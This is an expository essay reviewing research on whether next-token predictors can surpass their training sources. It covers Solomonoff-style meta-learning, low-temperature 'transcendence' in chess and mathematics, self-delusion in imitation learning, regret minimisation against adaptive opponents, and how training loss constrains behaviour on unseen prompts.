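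No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) lists three infinities that prevent this: there are infinitely many programs, some run forever, and outputs can be infinitely long. The programs that run forever are the most serious problem. If a program has printed nothing after a billion steps, no general method can determine whether it will print something later, so nobody can finish adding up the weights.

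### Training networks on random programs

Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's mixture, but it is easy to sample from it by running a randomly chosen program. The mixture result implies that a perfect predictor of these samples would perform Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues were the first to train neural networks on such samples.

The researchers wrote random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. These limits keep the computation finite, and the resulting mixture approaches Solomonoff's as the limits rise. Because most random programs produce dull output, the researchers also favoured more promising instruction sequences, which produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that the mixture remains universal under such a preference as long as every finite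 program still has some chance of being selected. They then trained five types of network, each in three sizes.

Grau-Moya and colleagues first tested the method on simpler data with a known optimal predictor. In a variable-order Markov source, the next symbol's probabilities depend on a number of preceding symbols that varies with the context. An algorithm called Context Tree Weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture over these sources. After training on such data, the largest transformer matched the algorithm, and the largest LSTM came close. On a sample sequence, the transformer's predictions were almost identical to the algorithm's.

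There was no exact standard for the networks trained on random programs, only a rough benchmark calculated from the data-generating programs, which the networks never saw. Larger networks had lower losses, and all of them beat the benchmark, but it is too loose to show how close they came to Solomonoff induction.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether this training helped with other tasks by giving the networks 15 algorithmic problems, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, without further training. The paper's summary describes the transfer as successful, but the detailed results show only a small increase in accuracy for the transformers. The LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources.

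Both the transformers and the LSTMs nearly matched the ideal predictor at the training length. On Markov sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times that length, the transformers failed badly and the LSTMs declined more gently, whereas Context Tree Weighting works at any length.

In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to language models. Web text includes code, mathematics and stories, so they think pretraining approximates Solomonoff induction with a prior that favours human concerns. They accept that the approximation is still far from the ideal and can never be exact.

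Their evidence at this scale comes from compression. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because it can store likely symbols in few bits. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on text, compressed small images to 48% of their original size and speech recordings to 21%. The specialised formats PNG and FLAC achieved 62% and 30%. Small transformers trained on text could not do this, and one with 3.2 million parameters more than doubled the size of the images. These compression figures exclude the model itself, which in Chinchilla's case is far larger than the files.

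*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that any sufficiently general predictor will exploit visible statistical regularities, so good compression is compatible with Solomonoff induction but does not show that a model is doing it. For example, a short program can generate the digits of pi, but the digits contain no known statistical pattern that would help a compressor. Chinchilla's results are good evidence that a text model can adapt to unfamiliar data, but weak evidence that it does so by searching for the program that generated the data.

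### When the sources are people

People write most web text, so a perfect predictor would form hypotheses about who is writing, what they know and what they want to achieve. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous author janus, argues that such a model could do more than copy the people in its data. The essay compares this to physics, where people have observed only a tiny sample of events but have inferred laws that also predict events nobody has seen. A model that had learned the rules behind human text could similarly continue texts that nobody has written, such as a debate between two people who never met. On this view, what a model can learn from a dataset is limited by "the conditional structure of the universe" that all the texts together imply, rather than by the skill of the best writer.

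For example, one paper might report that a drug blocks a certain protein, and another that patients with some disease have too much of that protein. A perfect predictor would have to use both facts to predict the published results of a trial of the drug, even if no writer had ever connected them.

*Simulators* also distinguishes the model from the characters it simulates, comparing the model to the laws of physics and the characters to objects that obey them. One student's failure on an exam doesn't show that the laws of physics rule out a better result, and a wrong answer from one simulated character likewise shows little about what the model could produce with another prompt. The essay argues that a predictor can simulate characters with any goals and any level of skill up to the limit of its own power. A better predictor will not necessarily simulate more capable characters, since a perfect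 predictor of beginners' chess still plays like a beginner. The essay acknowledges that extracting a model's knowledge may not be easy.

### Answers that nobody has written

This matters most for unsolved problems. Suppose a user prompts a perfect predictor of web text with "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is". On the web, the next words might be "still unknown", an advertisement for a supplement or the start of a research proposal. Nobody has published a cure, so even if the model's internal computations somehow contained one, giving it a high probability here would increase the loss.

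Further training could even reduce how often a model gives better answers than any human writer would. An imperfect model might produce such answers by extending a pattern beyond its data, much as children who have learned the regular past tense often say "goed" until they learn the exception. To reach a lower loss, the model would then have to stop giving them.

The most likely continuation of a text is often the true one. For example, "5 + 4 =" is usually followed by 9, so a model that learns arithmetic predicts such text better. But where people are regularly wrong, a perfect predictor also gives probability to their errors. If 70% of the pages that begin in a certain way state a fact correctly and 30% get it wrong, it gives the truth a probability of 0.7. A model that gives the truth 0.9 has a higher loss, and training to reduce that loss makes the model less truthful.

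This argument has exceptions, because web text contains some answers that no reader could have worked out from the preceding words, such as the prime factors in Yudkowsky's list and the measurements in scientific papers. Given the methods section of a trial that nobody has run, a perfect predictor would produce the best available forecast of what the results section would report. That forecast could be extremely valuable, although it would also reproduce the errors and selective reporting of published research. The argument still applies to a cure for Alzheimer's, because no document in the data records one.

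### How far prompting helps

A prompt can make the predictor's output better than the average writer's. *Simulators* quotes a user who got the correct answer after telling GPT-3 to simulate a "supersmart version of itself". Such a prompt shifts weight in the mixture from careless writers to careful ones.

Asking for text from a source that would know the answer, such as a medical textbook from 2050, would not help, because a web corpus collected today contains no such textbooks. Text that claims to be from one comes from novelists or people experimenting with prompts, and a perfect predictor would continue it as they would. Adding a publisher and an edition number would not help either, because a novelist could invent those too. A prompt favours one source over another only if that source is more likely to have written it. To rule out the novelist, the user would have to include details that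 only a real textbook could contain, and might need to know much of the cure already.

*Simulators* raises its own doubts about a similar prompt, which asks for a solution from 2,000 years in the future. Even if an all-knowing model would answer it usefully, a model with limited computing power would have to produce the solution in the order an article presents it, which is probably a poor order for working it out.

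Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that a sufficiently long prompt can shift nearly all of an ideal predictor's weight to a single task, provided that task had some weight in pretraining. No prompt can do this if the task requires behaviour unlike that of any source in the pretraining mixture.

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on networks trained on coin tosses, with each coin's probability of heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the ideal forecast for heads is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose the user wants forecasts for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of six tosses with one head gives 0.25, and one with no heads gives 0.125, so no prompt of that length gives 0.2. A prompt of 100 tosses with 20 heads gives 0.206, and later tosses hardly change that forecast.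 They tried every possible six-toss prompt on the trained networks, and none was optimal.

They then set a harder target, the game with coins A and B from the start of this section. Both coins lie within the range covered in training, but the user now wants the model to consider only these two. No sequence of tosses can achieve this, because tosses always concentrate the weight around a single value. Even soft prompts, which replace tokens with optimised lists of numbers that correspond to no actual text, failed here, although they had succeeded with the single coin. Further training of the network's parameters succeeded. A prompt can therefore fail even when every part of the desired behaviour was in the training data.

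Supervised fine-tuning can change the mixture so that answers reliably follow questions. The model then predicts what the people who wrote the example answers would write, and those people do not know how to cure Alzheimer's.

Deciding which tasks are new to a model trained on the web is harder, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. No document contains a proof of a theorem that is still unproved, but many contain proofs that were new when they were written, so working on an open problem has some weight in the mixture of tasks. *Simulators* accordingly recommends prompts that start a truth-seeking process over prompts that demand an answer. A perfect predictor would continue such a process as people would, including their dead ends. If one attempt in a thousand would succeed, about one sample in a thousand would contain a correct proof, and a proof checker could find it. This method is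 much less useful for finding a cure, because nobody can test thousands of proposed cures cheaply.

Text may also be insufficient to identify the causes behind it. If two coins land heads equally often, you cannot tell from any record of tosses which one is silver. Solomonoff's guarantee has the same limit, because it covers the accuracy of predictions about further data from the same source, but not whether the explanation of that data is correct. Internet text is noisy and written by a vast number of people, so many different accounts of human psychology or of a disease may fit it equally well. *Simulators* concedes that a passage usually leaves open much of the situation that produced it, and that several sets of "laws" could predict the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere. A perfect Bayesian predictor would then divide its weight among them, however much computing power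 it had. Scientists can often settle such questions with an experiment, but a model learning from a fixed collection of documents cannot run one.

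## Can a predictor of human behaviour act better than the humans?

The perfect predictor of beginners' chess plays like a beginner only because the program picks each move at random, according to its forecast probability. If the program always chose the most likely move, it might play much better with the same forecast. A predictor's performance therefore depends on the rule for choosing actions from its forecasts, as well as on its loss.

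### Why sampling cannot beat the best expert

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for a model that outperforms every source of its training data. In their setting, *k* experts produce the data. For each situation *x*, one expert picked at random supplies an action *y*, and a reward measures how good the action is. The model sees situations and actions but never the rewards. With unlimited data and no limits on what it can represent, the model with the lowest loss gives each action the average of the experts' probabilities:

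$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

Drawing an action from this average is the same as picking an expert at random and doing what that expert would do. The model's expected reward *R* is therefore the average of the experts' expected rewards, and an average is never higher than its largest member:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

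The proof assumes that every expert contributes equally in every situation and that the program samples from the model's unmodified probabilities.

### Lowering the temperature

Developers often change those probabilities before sampling. They raise each one to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}.$$

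The number τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely actions, and near 0 the program almost always takes the most likely one.

Suppose three chess players each find the best move in some position with probability 0.4, and each makes a different mistake when they miss it.

| | Best move | Mistake A | Mistake B | Mistake C |
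|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Model of all three | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Ordinary sampling from the model finds the best move 40% of the time, no more often than any of the players. Lowering the temperature raises this to 57% at 0.5 and 84% at 0.25, and always choosing the most likely move gives the best move every time. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. Each player chooses a mistake more often than the best move, but the best move is the only one that all three sometimes choose.

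The result depends on the players making different mistakes. If all three made the same mistake, the model would give it a probability of 0.6. A program that chose the most likely move would then always be wrong, while ordinary sampling would still be right 40% of the time.

Low temperature can also improve on a single source whose errors are scattered. For example, a player might know the best move but pick at random from all 20 legal moves 70% of the time. The best move then has a probability of 0.335 and every other move has 0.035, so always choosing the most likely move removes all the errors.

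### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training transformers with 50 million parameters on about a billion human games from Lichess, a chess website. The models learned to predict game records one character at a time. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300 and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. To rate the models, the researchers played them against the chess program Stockfish at three difficulty settings, with 100 games at each. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

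At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Most of the gain came from relatively few positions. The researchers took positions from games that the 1000 model had played and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance from 37.8% to just under 40%, and in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but make different blunders at critical moments.

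Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions that had occurred more than 100 times, players' moves were most varied in the data with the 1000 limit and least varied in the data with the 1500 limit. On this view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. Stronger players share more of their remaining mistakes, and a vote cannot remove shared mistakes.

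This explanation is plausible, but it relies on only three datasets, and the diversity measure leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. A limit on how well a model of this size can play from text alone would also explain why no model got far beyond 1500.

A rating of 1500 is well within human ability, so the models outperformed the people they had learned from but not people in general. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

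### From single moves to long answers

Low temperature can make a large difference to language models too. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 500 competition mathematics problems. It solved 39.0% with ordinary sampling and 63.1% at a temperature of 0.25. A post-trained version of the model improved only from 73.1% to 75.4%, and it did slightly worse on graduate-level science questions at the lower temperature. These figures compare each model with itself, so they do not show that either model outperformed the people who wrote its training text.

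When an answer is many tokens long, lowering the temperature at each token is not the same as favouring the most likely answer. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.2 each, as in the chess example, but all the wrong answers begin with the same word. That word has a probability of 0.6, so a program that takes the most likely token at each step chooses it and always gets the answer wrong, while a program that compared whole answers would choose the right one.

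No program can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du use an approximate method. It repeatedly rewrites part of an answer, starting from a random point, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. With this method, base models nearly matched versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

Talwar and colleagues found that such methods search for probable answers rather than sample whole answers at a lower temperature, which would take an infeasible amount of computation. Simpler searches do about as well. One of the more elaborate methods raised the Qwen base model's score to 70.6%. A simple procedure scored 70.0% by writing 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeping copies of only the four most probable.

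Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the intended distribution more closely, and the Qwen base model collapsed into answers that were far too short. Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so short answers tend to be more probable than long ones, whether or not they are correct. Favouring what most writers agree on is useful only when that is also what the user wants.

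### Three ways to surpass the sources

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform its sources. One is this kind of voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. Another is skill selection, in which the model answers each question as the people who know that subject would. The third is skill generalisation, in which the model combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer.

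Selection can work even at the ordinary temperature. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer write all the training text. Each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, where they are right 90% of the time, and 10% of the text on the other's subject, where they are right 10% of the time. On an equal mix of questions, either one alone would be right half the time. A model that samples from the predicted answers is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time in both subjects. The earlier proof does not rule this out, because the two writers do not contribute equally to every subject. On medical questions alone, though, the doctor's 90% is still better than the model's 82%.

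Abreu and colleagues tested the three routes using fictional facts. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, an online database, and kept its structure but replaced the names of people and places with invented ones, so that no model could already have been trained on the facts. Each simulated expert then wrote paragraphs based on its own beliefs, including false ones.

In a denoising experiment, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on their paragraphs answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it chose the most likely token at each step. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

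For selection, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate if the experts wrote mainly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as they wrote more about other areas. Web text may often fail to meet this condition, since people without expertise also write at length about medicine and law.

Generalisation was much harder. Each test question required two facts, and no single expert knew both. For example, a question might ask for a person's country of birth when one expert knew the town where the person was born and another knew which country the town is in. The training text included 80,000 examples of similar two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most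 common answer of the right type. More varied phrasing raised the model's accuracy to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering, its accuracy exceeded 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem back into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

Denoising and selection can produce better overall performance than any single source. A player who avoids everyone's blunders is stronger than any of the players, and a model that draws on experts in every field knows more than any one of them. But some source could already have given each individual answer. Only generalisation produces answers that no source could have given, and in these experiments it did so by joining facts already in the data. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy does not cover "skill discovery". The transformers that learned to infer hidden rows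 of a table, in the experiments by Finzi and colleagues, come closer to skill discovery, since the program that generated their data never made such inferences.

### When a model treats its own guesses as evidence

Another problem arises when a model takes several actions in a row. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate it in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The training records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

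In every record, the opened box contains the prize. A perfect predictor therefore gives each box a 0.5 probability of being opened and, once it sees which box the expert opened, predicts the prize with certainty. If the model chooses the box instead, it picks one at random, again predicts the prize with certainty, and finds a frog half the time. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, and the model mistakenly treats its own choice the same way. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion. More data of the same kind would not correct it, because the model already predicts the records perfectly.

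Language models can make this mistake because they are trained with teacher forcing. In training, every preceding token is evidence about what the source knew, but in generation some of those tokens are the model's own guesses. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model asked about a research paper. Unsure of the author, it guesses "Maxwell". In the training data, people who name an author usually know who it is, so the model's later predictions treat Maxwell's authorship as established and elaborate on the error. The result may be perfectly typical text, and it is a mistake only because the user wanted to know about a real paper.

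The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In the theory of causation, an intervention sets a variable from outside, so its value carries no information about its usual causes. If someone pushes a barometer's needle to "storm", its position no longer says anything about the weather. Let θ be the fact that the expert knew, *a* the action and *o* the result that followed. The ordinary calculation is on the left, and the calculation for an intervention, written do(*a*), is on the right:

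$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The calculation on the right omits *P*(*a* | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken the action. The model still learns from the result of its action.

Ortega and colleagues compare the two calculations on a gambling machine with five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model that does not know the best arm pulls arm 3 at random. Before the pull, arm 3 has a probability of 0.20 of being the best. After it, the two calculations give these values:

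| Result of the pull | Own action treated as evidence | Own action treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| No payout | 0.33 | 0.08 |

A model that treats its own action as evidence becomes more confident in arm 3 after pulling it, even when the arm gives no reward. In Ortega and colleagues' three sample runs of this method, the model settled on the wrong arm twice. In one of them, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In all three runs with interventions, the model tried more arms early on and later mostly pulled the best one. Three runs only illustrate the difference, but the calculation explains it.

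Ortega and colleagues train a model to behave this way by letting it act and then having an expert who knows θ show what they would have done in the resulting situation. The expert must be available during training, because recorded demonstrations do not contain the expert's reaction to the model's mistakes. How to learn the right behaviour from recordings alone was still an open problem in 2021. The problem is small when the context already reveals what the expert knew, because an action then adds no further evidence.

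Further training on the model's own attempts can also help, since this data includes what happens when someone acts without the expert's knowledge. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a game in which a model had to open a lock whose full code only the expert players knew. After training on its own successes and failures, the model's unjustified confidence that the lock would open fell to about an eighth of its previous level. Its success rate barely changed, from 16% to 17%, because it still did not know the code.

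### Asking a predictor to win

If the records include results, a program can prompt the model to predict the moves of a player who goes on to win. The resulting play can be better than that of the players in the data, but Douglas and colleagues found a flaw in this method, which they call predictor-policy incoherence.

Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. Suppose all the players in the data choose at random. One game in eight consists of three diamonds, and one in four starts with a heart and wins, so two thirds of the winning games start with a heart. A perfect predictor prompted for a winning game therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, although starting with a diamond is better.

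The predictor avoids starting with a diamond because most players who did so went on to spoil their chances. The predictor would not make their mistake, because every winning record that starts with a diamond continues with two more, and it would follow those records. But it makes its first choice as though a random player would make the later ones.

Even so, the model wins 67% of its games, compared with 37.5% for the players in the data. A new model trained on these games and again asked for a win starts with a diamond half the time and wins 75% of its games. Further rounds raise this to 83% and then 90%. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in games with a limited number of moves and situations, repeating the procedure leads to optimal play, provided that the original players tried each move at least some of the time.

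They also trained a small transformer on every possible game of noughts and crosses. It played first against a random opponent, with a draw counting as half a win, and scored 0.57 when it wasn't asked to win and 0.71 when it was. After two rounds of training on its own games, it scored 0.83. By then it was no longer just a predictor of its original data, and training a model on the better of its own attempts is close to reinforcement learning.

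### Predicting the opponent and choosing a reply

A program can use its predictions of someone's behaviour to choose a reply instead of copying that behaviour. Suppose an opponent at rock paper scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A perfect imitator also plays rock half the time. A program that uses the same forecast to choose the best reply always plays paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them. It also needs to know the rules and what counts as winning, which are not part of the forecast.

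Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, study when this approach works. They measure success by regret, the amount by which the best single action, repeated in every round, would have outperformed the program. Over *T* rounds, let θₜ be the opponent's move in round *t*, πₜ the program's choice, which may be random, and *U* the payoff. The regret per round is

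$$\text{regret} = \max_{a} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\, U(a, \theta_t) - U(\pi_t, \theta_t) \,\bigr].$$

If a program guesses 55 out of 100 bits correctly, and always guessing 1 would have been right 60 times, its regret is 0.05. Regret can be negative, because a program that changes its guesses at the right moments can beat any fixed guess.

If the opponent's moves come from the training distribution and the model predicts that distribution perfectly, the best reply to the forecast has at least as high an expected payoff in every round as any other action. Mohri and colleagues conclude that the expected regret is at most zero. Strictly, this holds only when regret is measured against an action fixed in advance. Over 100 tosses of a fair coin, whichever of "always heads" and "always tails" turns out better will be right about 54 times on average, while no method of prediction can average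 more than 50. The per-round advantage of hindsight shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

Real models do not predict perfectly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, show how prediction errors affect decisions in a setting such as news recommendation. For every article and reader, their model generates a possible outcome, a click or no click, wherever the real outcome is unknown. A program then works out the best way of choosing articles for this completed table, and makes the next recommendation accordingly. Because the generated outcomes vary, the program keeps trying articles that might turn out to be good. The researchers prove that

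$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{|A|\,H}{2T}} \;+\; \sqrt{2\,\bigl(\ell(p_\theta) - \ell(p^*)\bigr)}.$$

Here the program's benchmark is the best rule from a chosen class of rules for matching articles to readers, not a single article. |*A*| is the number of articles, and *H* measures how uncertain the best choices are at the start. The last term depends only on the model's excess loss, the difference between its loss ℓ(*p*_θ) and the lowest possible loss ℓ(*p*\*).

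Near-optimal prediction does guarantee near-optimal behaviour here, but the prediction has to be extremely good. The excess loss is summed over every article and every round. With ten articles and 500 rounds, as in the experiments, an average excess of 0.0001 nats per prediction adds up to 0.5, which makes the last term 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing. The proof also assumes that readers arrive from a known distribution and do not change in response to the recommendations. In the experiments, the method did better than the guarantee requires. It outperformed a program that used the same model but always chose the article with the highest predicted reward, and models with a lower loss led to lower regret.

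### Opponents who adapt

An opponent who knows the model can exploit it. Suppose a program guesses each bit of a sequence by choosing the one to which the model assigns the higher probability. An opponent who can work out this guess chooses the other bit every time. The program is never right, while always guessing the more common bit would have been right at least half the time, so the regret is at least 0.5. Mohri and colleagues prove that such a game exists for every prediction model, however accurate it is on its training distribution.

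A program that randomises its choices can avoid this, as long as its forecasts also respond to what the opponent does. A model that always gives 1 a probability of one third will lose to an opponent who always plays 1. Mohri and colleagues consider a model that instead forecasts each bit from how often 1 has come up so far, using the formula that is ideal for a coin of unknown bias. If the program chooses at random but strongly favours actions with a higher predicted payoff, its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

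This frequency model would be a poor predictor of most real data, so Mohri and colleagues combine it with the original model. Their procedure follows the original model's forecasts while tracking the regret they would have caused so far. If that regret exceeds the frequency model's by more than a set margin, the procedure switches to the frequency model for the rest of the game. This almost never happens on data from the training distribution. The combined model has low regret against every opponent but produces nearly the same distribution of sequences as the original.

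They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The paper's summary describes the distributions as "exponentially close". The theorem bounds the distance by the number of actions divided by *T* to the power α, where the user can choose any positive α. With two actions, 1,000 rounds and α = 2, the distance is at most 0.000002. A higher α brings the distributions closer but allows more regret to build up before the procedure switches.

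It would therefore almost never be possible to tell from training data whether a model was the exploitable original or the protected version. (Other proofs that models with nearly the same loss can behave differently do not involve an opponent.) Mohri and colleagues point out that the protected version is also hard to learn from ordinary samples because the two distributions are so close. They instead trained a small transformer on a mixture of ordinary sequences and sequences on which the original model had failed.

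The ordinary sequences had 1,024 bits. Each bit was a 1 with probability one third in the first half and two thirds in the second half. A good predictor guesses 0 and then switches to 1, so it is right two thirds of the time, while either fixed guess is right half the time. The original transformer accordingly had a regret of about −0.16. The protected transformer matched this, and its regret was near or below zero on all the other sources the researchers tried. The theorem allows it to be closer to the original than it was, however. The total variation distance between the two was about 0.76, compared with 0.42 between two copies of the original that differed only in their random starting points. This measure accumulates small differences over a thousand bits. For a single bit, the average distance was about 0.02 in both comparisons.

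The guarantee also requires the model's input to include the whole game. Most language models have a context window, a limit on how many preceding tokens they can use. Suppose a source produces 500 random bits and then repeats them in the same order. A model with a 500-bit window can predict the second half perfectly by copying the oldest bit in the window. If an opponent instead produces 500 random bits followed by the opposite of each, the same model will get every bit in the second half wrong. In both sequences, the bits in the window always look random. The model can't detect its errors because the bit each prediction was based on leaves the window as soon as the predicted bit enters.

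The model would be right about a quarter of the time, while either fixed guess would be right half the time, because each bit and its opposite both appear. A model that stopped copying would avoid the regret but would no longer predict the original source. Mohri and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for some sources. With a window half as long as the game, every model either differs from the original by a total variation distance of more than 1/24 or has a regret of more than 1/24 against some opponent. A longer window resolves the conflict, because the model can then compare its recent predictions with what happened. The remaining regret shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of extra tokens.

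## Does the training loss settle what a model does on unfamiliar inputs?

Mohri and colleagues' exploitable and protected models behave almost identically until an opponent tries to exploit them. Ordinary users can also take a model outside its training distribution by asking for something that few or no documents contain. Researchers disagree about how well a low loss predicts what the model will do on such inputs.

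### Forecasting behaviour from the loss

In his post *Four usages of loss in AI*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner regards the loss as a signal that changes the network during training. He argues that people should say how they want a trained system to reason, and why a given loss would produce that reasoning. A commenter from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, made the case for relying on the loss, replying that it often helps to ask the simpler question of whether a behaviour would lead to a high loss.

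The commenter gave two reasons. The first was that, given enough time, the optimiser corrects behaviour that raises the loss. The second was that selecting a model for low loss across a broad range of situations gives some reason to expect low loss in other situations too. The commenter took Turner to be advising people not to expect this, and to think instead about how each training step shapes what the model is trying to do. The commenter thought this approach was also worthwhile, but wanted to see it improve predictions about existing systems such as language models.

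When someone asked what it had to improve on, the commenter described the forecasting rule from the opening section: assume that GPT-3 has certain knowledge and reasoning abilities, then ask what the best next-token prediction would be for a system that had them. By this rule, a clumsy poem on a page of clumsy amateur poetry does not show that GPT-3 cannot write a better one, because a clumsy poem is the best prediction there. The commenter had found that the rule generally works well, and that many of its apparent failures disappear when the training distribution is examined more carefully. The commenter expected that the rule would be an extremely strong entry in a contest to write short advice for people predicting GPT-3's output.

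A forecaster who uses the rule has to know which knowledge and abilities the model has, and the loss does not show this. The commenter acknowledged that this depends on uncertain facts about what language models can learn. The rule also assumes that every prompt has a best prediction. *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective* lists several ways to define GPT-3's task beyond its training data. The task could be to predict the next word with no further assumption, or to predict it assuming that the text is typical of the internet in 2019 or is a random sample from GPT-3's own dataset. These definitions call for much the same predictions on the training data, but they can call for different ones on a news report dated 2026. Under the assumption that the text is from 2019, the model should treat the report as fiction or a misprint, while without that assumption it might continue the report as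 news.

Another commenter under Turner's post asked how the fact that training selected a model for low loss could guarantee anything about its general behaviour. Several theorems now give partial answers.

### Prompts that the training data never produce

A model's total excess loss on a document is a sum over contexts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{c} p(c)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c)\bigr).$$

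Here *c* is any possible opening of a document, *p*(*c*) is the probability that a document from the training distribution begins that way, and the last factor is the model's excess loss on the next token. If *p*(*c*) is zero, the context adds nothing to the sum, whatever the model predicts next. The training distribution also doesn't define a correct prediction for such a context, because calculating it would require dividing zero by zero.

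Reizinger and colleagues demonstrate this with their toy language, whose strings obey two rules: they have equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s, and no *a* follows a *b*. The prompt *abaa* breaks the second rule, but a model can still satisfy the first by adding two *b*s. They call this rule extrapolation. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) studies the same behaviour and gives the example of *bbaab*, which a model can complete as *bbaaba*. A model that stops after *abaa*, or adds ten more *a*s, has exactly the same loss on the training distribution as one that adds two *b*s.

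Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on every string in the language up to length 256. They then gave it all the eight-letter prompts that cannot begin a legal string and counted how often the completed string had equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s. For comparison, they trained two other kinds of model with an additional loss on completions of illegal prompts, using completions with unequal numbers of *a*s and *b*s for one kind and equal numbers for the other.

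| Training | Loss on held-out strings | Equal numbers after illegal prompts | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 34–63% |
| With unequal completions added | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| With equal completions added | 0.0199 | 83% | 63–100% |

The losses are not exactly equal, but the formula shows that they could be. The loss alone could not have shown whether a model would never, sometimes or nearly always follow the rule.

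Reizinger and colleagues attribute the ordinary model's 43.7% to inductive bias, since nothing in its objective rewarded the behaviour. Their chance level of zero, measured on untrained networks, makes this result look stronger than it is. Of the 251 illegal prompts with eight letters, 69 already contain four of each letter, so a model that stopped after every prompt would score 27%. The ordinary models did better than that, but their results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting points, so the inductive bias favoured the rule here but did not reliably produce it.

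### Rare prompts and in-context learning

Few real prompts have a probability of exactly zero. If every context had some positive probability, only one set of forecasts would achieve the lowest possible loss. But no real model reaches that minimum, and in the formula above a context with a tiny *p*(*c*) adds almost nothing to the excess.

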